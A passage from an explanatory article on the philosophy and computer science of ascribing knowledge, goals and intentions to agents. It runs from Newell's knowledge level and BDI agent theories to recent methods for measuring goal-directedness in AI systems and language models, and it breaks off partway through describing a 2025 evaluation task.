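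McCarthy also wanted more from an ascription than Dennett did. For Dennett, "all there is to being a true believer" is that others can reliably predict one's behaviour by the intentional strategy. McCarthy objects in his notes that someone could predict the planets' motions perfectly for any length of time without discovering that energy and momentum are conserved. Similarly, people want to be able to say that no argument would convince a certain man that 2 + 2 = 5. This claim covers everything that might happen to him, so it goes beyond any record of successful predictions. Newell's law is general in the same way, because it covers any action an agent might know about.

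### Clancey moves knowledge into the surroundings

William Clancey, an AI researcher who had built teaching programs based on MYCIN, proposed a different reading in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (1989). He argued that a knowledge-level description describes how a system interacts with its surroundings, as seen by an observer, and that it is a mistake to treat it as an inventory of things stored inside the system. On this view, knowledge engineers who interview a mechanic are building a model of what she does among robots, tools and colleagues, rather than extracting rules from her head.

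Suppose a robot has a single rule, to keep the wall on its left. In one building this rule always brings it to room 12, and an observer may say that it knows the way. In another building, the same rule takes it to a cupboard. The robot's knowledge of the way to room 12 therefore depended on both its program and the first building.

McCarthy's notes on Dennett include a case that fits Clancey's argument, though McCarthy used it to make a point about syntax. An ordinary thermostat has its own wire to the furnace, and the wire determines what the signal concerns, so a bare signal is enough. If the thermostat shares a communication line with other devices, and the furnace can also refill its water tank, the thermostat has to add information to distinguish its message from the others, even though its decisions are no more complicated than before. Engineers have moved part of the meaning from the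 wiring around the device into the message.

Clancey's point raises a difficulty for Newell's claim that the knowledge level is just another computer level. An engineer can describe the robot's computer at the lower levels without mentioning the building, but she can't state what the robot knows without mentioning it, because the building is what the robot knows about. Newell did let his observer see the environment, but he still counted the result as a description of the agent.

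The argument is less convincing for a robot with a map. If someone moves that robot to another building without updating its map, it will try to follow the old corridors, and an observer who knows about the map can predict its mistakes. The robot carries the information inside it from one building to the other. Newell's principle applies easily here, since it predicts an agent's actions from what the agent believes about the world, correct or not. The wall-follower has nothing that an observer could describe as a mistaken belief about corridors. Clancey is right that the same success can come from a map or from wall-following, and that watching a robot in one building may not reveal which.

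### Marr's computational level and Pylyshyn's semantic level

Other researchers proposed levels that look like Newell's. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three in his book *Vision* (1982), and Zenon Pylyshyn used three in his work on the foundations of cognitive science. Basden asked Newell how three-level schemes could be compatible with his longer list. Newell answered that Dennett and Pylyshyn were not interested in the details of hardware, and so treated all the lower levels as one physical level. Marr's three levels divided the subject differently.

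| | Uppermost description | What it covers | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newell | Knowledge level | What an agent knows and wants | Programs, registers, circuits, devices |
| Dennett | Intentional stance | What a rational system would believe and desire | Design, physics |
| Marr | Computational level | What a process computes, and why | Algorithm, hardware |
| Pylyshyn | Semantic level | The content of knowledge and goals | Symbols, physical mechanism |

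Marr's computational level concerns a particular task, such as finding the edges of doors in the robot's camera images. A computational description would specify which edges the software should find in which images, and why that is the right thing to compute. The level below would specify the algorithm. The edge-finder needs no goals of its own, and nobody has to assume that it is rational. Newell's description starts from the whole robot, which has goals and can act. Predicting at the knowledge level that the robot will go through the door means assuming that some part of it can find doors.

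Newell regarded his levels as things that a system has, whereas Michael Dawson, whom Young and West cite, uses a modified version of Marr's scheme and regards its levels as ways of inquiring about a system. McCarthy noted that Marr's top level is not the most abstract one, since one can still ask why that function was chosen. In the robot's case, the reasons would include its goal of delivering parcels, which brings one back to Newell's level.

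Dividing research in this way appealed to people who wanted to start with the highest level of description. Kirsh (1983) examined the foundations of an approach in which researchers first interpret a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals, then infer what kind of design could produce them. Marr's followers work in a similar order, but they start by specifying a function, which doesn't require interpreting anything as rational.

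Pylyshyn's semantic level is much closer to Newell's knowledge level. Newell wrote in 1988 that Pylyshyn was using his notion under another name, and he had "no doubt" that the top two levels corresponded. Pylyshyn also agreed that the upper level is not enough. In a 1989 passage quoted in the reference article *Intentional stance*, he wrote that psychologists need the symbol level to explain why some tasks take longer or lead to more errors.

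Their emphasis differs, however. Pylyshyn assumed that symbolic expressions encode the content of knowledge and goals, so his semantic level describes what expressions inside the system mean. Newell began with an observer who ascribes whatever knowledge would make the agent's actions rational. He then explained this knowledge by the agent's data and processes together, which need not include a separate expression for each thing the agent knows. The belief about the queen fits Newell's account more easily, because under Pylyshyn's wording the program has that belief only if some expression in the program encodes it.

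### How do symbols come to be about anything?

All of these descriptions mention things outside the system. The robot knows that route B leads to room 12, and the thermostat believes that the room is cold. Newell acknowledged that the knowledge level assumes this aboutness without explaining it. He left part of the explanation to the symbol level, where a symbol designates something if the system can act on that thing or behave in ways that depend on it. He left the rest to the levels below, which contain the mechanisms that make designation possible.

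Newell's definition works well for memory addresses and for simple dealings with the world, as when the robot's symbol for room 12 guides its motors to a particular door. It is harder to apply when the system makes a mistake. If route B is blocked and the robot's data lead it to set off along B anyway, its behaviour does not depend on the actual state of the route. The definition has to allow the data to represent B as open even when B is blocked.

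A frog that snaps at a lead pellet raises the same difficulty. McCarthy considered whether the detector in its eye had wrongly signaled a fly, or had correctly signaled a small dark object that the brain mistook for food. He thought either description was possible, but he preferred to credit the frog with a desire to satisfy its hunger, because someone who sees it only as an eater of dark objects can explain less about it. He added that the answer might become clearer if the frog's brain rejected some of the dark spots the eye passed on, since the eye would then plainly be a detector of dark objects.

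Putnam gave the more extreme example of Twin Earth, a planet where the lakes contain a different liquid that behaves just like water. A robot built on Earth and secretly moved there would report "This is water" and be wrong, although nothing inside it had changed. As an engineer, McCarthy was not worried, because such a liquid seems chemically impossible and the robot would achieve its goals anyway. But his judgment that the report is wrong depends on where the robot was built and what its builders meant.

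Basden holds that symbols are about something only if someone interprets them, and he identifies this interpreter with the observer in Newell's theory. If Basden is right, the observer supplies part of what makes a data structure knowledge, and Newell's position moves closer to the one Newell attributed to Dennett. To avoid this, Newell would need to explain how the robot's data come to be about room 12 through its own interactions with the building, even when nobody is watching or the data are wrong. Kirsh later listed among AI's disputed assumptions the idea that researchers can study cognition as a disembodied process before solving this problem, by then called symbol grounding.

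## What did theories of belief, desire and intention add?

Suppose the delivery robot knows that routes A and B would both serve its goals, and it has set off along A. At each corner, Newell's principle selects both routes again, so an observer who relies on it can't rule out that the robot will turn round. People and well-designed robots tend to keep to a route once they have chosen it. Newell's agent has knowledge and goals, but his theory doesn't include choices that persist.

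If an observer treats the choice as more knowledge, the robot also needs the goal of keeping to its choices, because knowing that it chose A doesn't by itself give it a reason to stay on A. The observer then needs to know when that goal gives way to others. From the 1980s, some philosophers and AI researchers instead treated the persisting choice as a separate state, alongside belief and desire, and called it an intention.

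### Why limited time makes intentions useful

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in a 1987 book that intentions play a part in reasoning that beliefs and desires can't play. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack turned this argument into a design for artificial agents. The design starts from the fact that deliberation takes time. The longer an agent thinks, the more likely the world is to change and undermine the assumptions behind its thinking. An agent with unlimited computing power could recompute the best action at every instant, but a real agent needs some way to think less.

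Plans that an agent has already adopted help by giving it a definite problem to work on and by ruling out options that conflict with them. Someone who has decided to read a certain book today only has to work out how to get it, perhaps from a library or a shop. If she then plans to buy it with cash, she can rule out spending all her cash at lunch. If she has planned only to buy the book, she can still consider spending all her cash at lunch, because she could pay for the book by card. Bratman and colleagues thought plans should usually be partial in this way, since details fixed far ahead often turn out to be useless.

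A plan can't save any thinking if the agent keeps reopening it, so plans have to be fairly stable. They also have to be open to revision, because the agent made them without knowing everything that would happen. In the design, a filter discards options that are incompatible with current plans, and an override mechanism lists the kinds of event that justify reconsidering a plan anyway. Suppose the robot is carrying a parcel to room 12 when it gets a request to go to room 5 at once. The filter discards the request unless it triggers the override, as a fire alarm might. Bratman and colleagues distinguished four outcomes for an incompatible option:

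| Does it trigger the override? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent thinks again and changes its plan |
| Yes | No | The agent thinks again and keeps its plan |
| No | No | The agent carries on and saves the time |
| No | Yes | The agent carries on and passes up the new option |

The last outcome isn't always a mistake, since even deliberation that ends in a better plan takes time.

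Deciding whether to reconsider takes time as well. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasised cases in which an agent keeps a plan out of habit, without considering whether to change it. He defended a limited form of the view that one should judge such habits by their consequences, and tried to avoid the charge of "rule-worship", sticking to a rule even when breaking it would plainly be better.

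The argument also shows how far intentions depart from Newell's theory. He left the limits on an agent's time to the symbol level, and an agent without those limits would have little need of intentions for this purpose. An observer who ascribes an intention is therefore allowing for the time that thinking takes, though she still doesn't need to know how the program stores anything. The task layer of KADS similarly brought part of the process into the description.

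### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, gave the first widely used formal definition. Bratman held that intention can't be reduced to belief and desire, but Cohen and Levesque built it out of beliefs and goals by specifying how they change over time. Their basic notion is a persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write as P-GOAL(*x*, φ). An agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ if:

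- *x* has chosen that φ be true later, though it is not true now, or CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ);
- *x* believes that φ is not true now, or BEL(*x*, ¬φ);
- *x* will not give up this choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true, or BEFORE( BEL(*x*, φ) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(*x*, LATER φ) ).

BEL means "believes", ¬ "not", ∨ "or", and □ "always from now on". BEFORE(*p*, *q*) means that if *q* ever comes true, *p* comes true first. So if the robot has a persistent goal of being in room 12, it will keep that goal, even if a more attractive errand comes up, until it believes that it has arrived or that it never can.

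An intention to do an action *a* is a persistent goal of a special kind:

INTEND(*x*, *a*) ≡ P-GOAL(*x*, DONE(*x*, [BEL(*x*, HAPPENS *a*)]?; *a*))

The part in square brackets is a test of what *x* believes just before acting. The agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing it was about to do *a*. Without the test, a robot that intended to enter room 12 would fulfil its intention if someone bumped into it and it rolled through the door. Cohen and Levesque gave a similar definition for intending a state of affairs, such as the parcel being in room 12.

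In 1992 Munindar Singh found three faults in the theory, and Creel and colleagues describe them and try to repair them. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, never comes to believe that the goal is impossible, and is always right when it believes that it has succeeded. The theory then implies that the goal will come true, even if the agent does nothing. The theory also implies that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Once a robot has sounded its horn, for example, it believes that it has just done so, and an agent can't have a persistent goal for something it believes is already true. Finally, the theory implies that an agent can't pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance how to fit their steps together.

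Creel and colleagues deal with the horn example by attaching an expected outcome to each action, so the second blast has a different purpose from the first because it warns the people within earshot now. They also distinguish a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes it is carrying out a plan that will succeed. A further assumption prevents the agent from putting off a commitment forever. These repairs bring the definition closer to Bratman's view that people usually commit before they have worked out the details.

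### Rao and Georgeff's model

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff followed Bratman in treating intention as a basic state. The "BDI" in the title of their 1991 paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stands for belief, desire and intention. Each possible world in their logic is a tree that branches towards the future, so the logic can distinguish what an agent can choose from what its surroundings decide. Something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them.

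The logic also avoids an awkward result in Cohen and Levesque's theory, where an agent chooses everything it believes to be inevitable. A patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts would have to choose the pain as well as the filling. Rao and Georgeff require only that every world the agent believes possible contain a smaller tree of the futures the agent wants. The agent's goals may also include worlds it does not believe possible, such as one in which fillings are painless, so the patient need not have pain as a goal. The drawback is that worlds she has ruled out then help to define her goals.

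They described three commitment strategies, which differ in what allows an agent to drop an intention:

| Strategy | The agent keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | It believes that it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | It believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal |

If a locked door makes room 12 unreachable, a blindly committed robot keeps trying, while a single-minded robot gives up once it knows about the door. If the office cancels the delivery, only an open-minded robot stops. In symbols, single-minded commitment is:

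INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) ]

The sign ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Open-minded commitment replaces the last BEL with GOAL. An open-minded agent also gives up when it stops believing that success is possible, because in this logic an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable.

One of Rao and Georgeff's theorems has the weakness that Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theory. A blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, and they assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever, so the agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, whatever it intended and whether or not it acted. They acknowledged that this result was less useful than one would like. They then proved a version for single-minded agents that do only what they intend and keep their beliefs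 about where those actions lead.

### The control loop

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explained why a program would need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. Decision theory requires an agent to choose again whenever its surroundings change, which can use up the time available for acting. An ordinary computer program, once started, runs to the end, which can leave a robot following a plan that no longer makes sense. A stored intention lets the agent keep to its plan and reconsider only when something important changes, as long as it can recognise such changes quickly.

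Their program keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures, together with a queue of events. It then repeats these steps:

1. Read the event queue and list the options. A new parcel for room 12 gives the robot the options of taking it by A or by B.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If one of the intentions calls for a basic action now, such as moving forward, carry it out.
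5. Add any new outside events to the queue, such as a report of a locked door.
6. Drop desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled.
7. Drop those that have become impossible.

In this loop, the robot weighs A against B again only if an event puts that choice back on the list of options, rather than at every corner.

The design grew out of the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which Georgeff had developed with Amy Lansky. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (1987), they had already used explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to control a mobile robot. The main example in 1995 was OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft. Another agent worked out the best landing order and committed to it single-mindedly, keeping it until it believed that all the aircraft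 had landed or that the next one could not arrive at its assigned time. Decision theory would have required it to recalculate the whole sequence whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

### The Tileworld experiments

Experiments can address how often an agent should reconsider its intentions. *Introducing the Tileworld* described a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably, both of which researchers can adjust. Its hypothesis was that the right strategy for managing an agent's own thinking depends largely on the agent's surroundings.

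Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested commitment to plans in a simplified version of Tileworld. An agent moved around a grid with obstacles, where holes worth different numbers of points appeared at random, and it scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. Its effectiveness was the share of available points it won. Kinny and Georgeff varied how long planning took and how quickly holes appeared and vanished relative to the agent's steps. A "bold" agent finished each plan before making another, a "cautious" one replanned after every step, and others fell in between.

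A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a hole is 12 steps away and making a plan takes as long as two steps:

| Agent | Planning | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 1 × 2 = 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Plans every four steps | 3 × 2 = 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Plans before every step | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 | 36 |

If the hole lasts for 30 units of time, the cautious agent arrives too late. If it vanishes after three, the bold agent spends the next 11 units walking to where it was, while the cautious agent soon finds out and turns to another hole. If planning took no time, all the agents would arrive after 12 steps, and caution would cause no delay.

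In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, all the agents became less effective as the world changed faster. Bold agents did better when it changed slowly, but cautious agents tended to overtake them when it changed fast, unless planning took too long. Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that replanned when particular events occurred, such as the target disappearing or a nearer hole appearing. These agents did better than bold agents that ignored such events, and they didn't have to replan at every step, as one would expect if Bratman and colleagues were right about the override.

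Newell's theory lacked a measured connection between an agent's surroundings and the value of persistence, and these experiments provide one. But the agents learned of changes on the grid immediately and without effort. A robot in a real building has to spend time finding out that a door is locked, and it may not know which events matter. More recently, Cariani has returned to the question of which principles should govern when an artificial agent gives up a prior intention, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*.

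### Beliefs in a programming language

In *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993), Yoav Shoham proposed that programmers write programs in terms of beliefs, capabilities and commitments, and he designed a simple language, AGENT-0, for doing so. He defined a commitment as an obligation to another agent to act at a certain time, and a decision as a commitment to oneself.

An AGENT-0 program lists what the agent can do, what it believes at the start, and rules for taking on commitments. One of the robot's rules might be that if the office asks for a delivery at three o'clock, and the robot believes it is free then, it commits itself to the office to make the delivery. The interpreter repeatedly reads incoming messages, updates the agent's beliefs and commitments, and carries out the commitments that are due. Agents can inform one another of facts, request actions and withdraw requests.

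AGENT-0 makes clear what a commitment does in the program, but its agents don't reason from goals to actions. The robot can't commit to getting the parcel to room 12 by whatever means it can find, because the language has no planner. The programmer has to write rules that lead to the individual actions, so much of the knowledge of how to reach the goal remains with the programmer.

### Knowledge in a circuit

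Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling showed in 1986 that one can ascribe knowledge to a machine that contains no sentences at all. In their theory of situated automata, a part of a machine knows something if its present state guarantees it:

A component in state *v* knows φ if φ is true in every possible situation in which the component is in state *v*.

Suppose one wire in the robot is on only when the door on route B is open, and another is on only when the battery is above 20%. A circuit combines them so that its output is on only when both wires are. When the output is on, the robot knows that the door is open and the battery is above 20%, although it stores no statement about doors or batteries. A designer can do the reasoning beforehand, in logic, and build a circuit whose states carry the required information. Bratman and colleagues listed this as one way to avoid explicitly manipulating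 symbols while an agent is running. It fits Newell's view that logic is a tool for analysing what an agent knows and need not be what the agent uses to think.

Knowledge in this sense includes all its logical consequences, and the machine doesn't have to derive them. If the output guarantees that the door on B is open, it also guarantees that some door is open. More oddly, since 8,051 = 83 × 97 in every situation, the definition counts every wire in every machine as knowing it. The definition specifies what information a state carries, but not whether the machine can use it.

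The theory also deals badly with mistakes. If the door sensor occasionally sticks, its wire can be on while the door is shut, so the wire's being on never counts as knowledge that the door is open. Designers can exclude broken sensors from the situations they consider, but then the theory can't describe a robot whose sensor has broken. Newell's principle still applies to that robot, which sets off along B because it wrongly takes the door to be open.

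### Do the programs only borrow the words?

*Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) surveyed both the theory and the practice of building agents, but critics doubted the connection between the two. Rao and Georgeff reported that many system builders saw little practical relevance in the logics, which lacked complete sets of axioms and which no program could compute efficiently. The logics also make agents logically omniscient, meaning that they believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and likewise intend everything that follows from their intentions. A program with three data structures labelled "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" cannot do this.

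Rao and Georgeff conceded that their own loop, taken as a faithful version of the theory, was not a practical system, because it required proofs that no program can always find. In the working version, the agent holds only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". A robot built this way can store "the parcel is in room 11" but not "the parcel is in room 11 or room 12", a kind of partial knowledge that Levesque's theory was designed to express. To achieve things, the agent draws on a library of plans that people have written, each with a triggering event and the conditions under which it applies. Its intentions are stacks of plans that it has begun.

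Their main answer was that engineers can use the logic to specify how an agent should behave and to verify a design before anyone runs it, when slow proofs do less harm. This answers the objection that a logic is useless unless the agent reasons in it. But someone still has to show that the simplified program behaves as the logic requires, and describing both in the same vocabulary doesn't show that. When a step fails but the goal can still be reached in another way, a single-minded agent keeps its intention, while an agent written in AgentSpeak, a language that Rao later based on PRS, can lose the whole intention.

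The terms belief, desire and intention can be useful to programmers even where the logic does not fit. Rao and Georgeff reported that when plans replaced FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulation, the time needed to change a pilot's tactics fell from two months to less than a day. They credited the system's language, which let users write down what they knew without low-level programming. But they were reporting on a system they had built, and a good library of plans might have saved as much time without these terms. The survey *BDI Agent Architectures* describes theory and practice as having developed in parallel since then, with new ideas in semantics leading to new features in languages and architectures.

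Rao and Georgeff noted that a system specified by beliefs, desires and intentions need not contain a separate data structure for each. In Newell's terms, the specification is close to a knowledge-level description with commitment added, and the data structures belong to the symbol level. To tell whether an agent has intentions, an observer has to check whether it keeps to its choices under the conditions the specification names. A list labelled "intentions" is not enough, since a circuit without one might pass this test while a program with one fails. The intentional stance leads to the same test.

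### A level for societies of agents

OASIS and AGENT-0 involve agents that have to interact with other agents. Nicholas Jennings proposed a further level for such systems, immediately above the knowledge level, and developed it with José Campos in 1997. At this social level, the system is a society or organisation, its components are agents, and the description covers their roles, obligations and ways of influencing one another. The law of behaviour at this level is a principle of social rationality, under which a member of a responsible society may select an action whose joint benefit exceeds its joint loss.

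Suppose two delivery robots reach a lift together, and going first would gain one robot 2 units of benefit but lose the other 5. If the first robot's only goal is a quick delivery, Newell's principle predicts that it will take the lift. Jennings's principle does not permit this, because the joint loss is greater than the joint benefit, but it does permit the robot to wait, which loses it 2 and gains the other robot 5. The wording "may select" makes Jennings's principle closer to a norm than to a law that predicts what the robots will do.

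Basden compared Newell's levels with rival schemes and judged that some of the levels in the rival schemes are not true levels. He held that a collection of things at one level is still at that level, as a row of bits is still at the bit level, and that a higher level requires a new kind of meaning. By this test, the social level is doubtful if a society is only a group of agents, each with its own knowledge and goals. One could describe the polite robot at the knowledge level, as having the goal of reducing everyone's delays, and predict that it will wait.

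Roles and obligations are harder to absorb in this way. A hospital night porter's duties belong to the post, so they remain when one robot replaces another. Basden thought that social and cultural meaning needed a level above knowledge, and proposed one called the tacit level. Jennings's level would meet Newell's standard only if an observer could use roles and obligations to predict something about the hospital that does not follow from what each robot knows and wants. If the new porter does its rounds only because someone has told it to and it wants to comply, an observer can already predict this at the knowledge level.

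## How can one tell what a present AI system knows and wants?

To say that the hospital porter wants to comply, an observer needs some way of finding out what it wants. Newell thought she could infer its goals from its behaviour, since goals are fairly stable. In 1980 she could usually have asked the programmer as well. But nobody writes a list of goals and beliefs into a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous number of examples, so its behaviour matters more as evidence.

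Suppose the delivery robot comes to a fork, with room 12 on the left and room 5 on the right, and turns left. At least two descriptions fit:

- It wants to reach room 12 and knows that room 12 is on the left.
- It wants to reach room 5 and wrongly believes that room 5 is on the left.

The principle of rationality predicts a left turn in both cases. The observer can tell them apart by watching what the robot does next. If it reads the number on the door and goes back to the fork, the second description was probably right. But this reasoning assumes that the robot acts sensibly on what it knows. If it might also choose badly, many more descriptions fit its behavior.

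### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined this harder case. They were concerned with AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, and people often act against their own interests. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation:

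p(R) = π

The robot's left turn fits at least three such pairs:

| Reward for room 12 | Reward for room 5 | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward | Left |
| 0 | 1 | Choose the lowest reward | Left |
| 0 | 0 | Turn left whatever the rewards | Left |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. This is because the planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. The theorem holds even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation does not help. If someone swaps the two rooms and the robot now turns right, the first two pairs of planner and reward function both predict the turn, and the third needs only a longer list of habits to fit it.

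Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argued that the rule fails here:

1. Anyone who has a fitting pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. A fitting pair therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
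2. A few lines of code turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing. One such pair has no rewards and a planner that always follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. These empty pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
4. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also takes only a few lines. The description of someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst option is about as simple as the original.

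They also conjectured that a description most people would accept is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include the details of human error. In one experiment they cite, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of their argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single character.

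People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when others are being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, and called these normative assumptions.

Newell's principle of rationality is an assumption of this kind. It rules out a planner that chooses the worst option or ignores the rewards, but does less to rule out an agent that wants to do whatever it does. To exclude that agent, Newell also needed his requirements that goals concern the environment and stay fairly stable. Another drawback of the principle, which Dietterich pointed out, is that an observer can always find knowledge and goals that make a foolish choice look rational.

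### Agent or device?

Before asking which goals a system has, an observer might ask whether describing it by goals helps at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, gave a way to calculate the answer. They compared two kinds of prediction. A device reacts to its inputs by fixed rules, while an agent chooses actions that serve a goal. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

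P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability that the agent models, taken together, assigned to the path the system followed, and M_device is the corresponding probability for the device models.

They tested the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent model assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. A device model assumes that its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. Orseau and colleagues report the scores as negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction:

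| Path | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the magenta balloon, the scores differ by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. The path is therefore e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent models as under the device models, and the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 99.9%. The detour to the blue balloon is also attributed to an agent, because a simple device would be very unlikely to get there at all.

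The test classifies the wall-follower as a device, which supports Clancey's suspicion about the robot that reached room 12 by keeping the wall on its left. But the test can choose only between the models it is given, and no agent model in the experiment had the goal of staying near walls. Another weakness is that the formula gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device, although neither kind of model predicts it well.

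Orseau and colleagues treated whether a system is an agent or a device as subjective, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and can compute. If the observer allows device models of any length, some of them will simulate a goal-seeking agent. The agent description can then be shorter than the best device description by at most the length of the simulator, however long she watches.

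### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that observers should not rely only on what a system actually does. Their example is a rock that happens to fit a pipe. It blocks the water as well as any plug designed for the purpose, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would choose by a different rule if its actions had different effects.

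In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ice is slippery, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

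A mouse that wants cheese goes right. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this, the two figures change places and the mouse should go left. The test is whether the mouse's rule for choosing depends on the value the experimenter sets:

P(rule | do(*q* = 0.9)) ≠ P(rule | do(*q* = 0.1))

"Do" means that the experimenter sets the value rather than just observing it. Kenton and colleagues add a check that the mouse adapts because of what its movement achieves. The mouse should stop responding to *q* if moving no longer affects where it ends up.

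Similar experiments can separate ends from means. The mouse also adapts if the ice gets so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. This shows that the mouse wants the cheese and that its position matters only as a way to get it, which we couldn't learn just by watching it walk right many times.

The method requires an experimenter who can make the changes and a system that can find out about them. To guarantee a correct answer, Kenton and colleagues also assume that agents always choose what is best for them. They need such an assumption for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave, since a mouse that hated cheese and always chose its worst option would adapt in the same way.

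A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. McCarthy credited the thermostat with beliefs and a goal, but Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for good results. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy usually does not, because training has stopped.

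A language model's internal settings are also usually fixed after training, but a user can tell it in a sentence that two buttons have swapped functions. If it then presses the other button, it has done what a person must do to pass the test. Even if the model is only following its old policy with a new input, that makes little difference for predicting what it will do next, since Newell's agent also changes its actions when it learns something new.

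### Measuring how far behaviour serves a goal

A yes or no answer is too crude for a mouse that usually finds the cheese. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea that goals are worth ascribing when they help prediction into a score. They model a system that pursues a given goal with some degree of reliability and is otherwise as random as possible, then compare its predictions with pure guessing. For one decision between *n* options, the score is:

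MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π_β(action) is the probability that the model gives to the action actually taken, and β sets how reliably the model pursues the goal. Suppose the mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that choice 80%, so:

- Average score of the model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
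- Average score of guessing: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. The lectern that Dennett imagined also scores 0, because it has only one available action and so there is nothing to predict. The measure therefore excludes the lectern, which Newell's principle did not exclude.

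The score depends on which goals the observer considers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the observer counts performing those actions as a possible goal. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. One should instead measure the model's effect on something else, such as whether a customer gets a refund.

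A score for how strongly a program is directed at a goal can suggest the wrong goal. One experiment widened the target area on a small grid from one square to four and scored a program that followed the best policy for each size. As the task got easier, success became weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the target area. But the program always went to the nearest target squares, so it still looked strongly directed at those squares alone. Someone would have to block them to find out that the program would accept the others.

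### Do language models use what they can do?

A program can fail to reach a goal because it isn't able to, or because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the second kind of failure separately:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

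A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if that is not very well.

They used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high, with three, four or five blocks at a time. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering.** The model measures the blocks and builds the highest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so it pays to measure several times.
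- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
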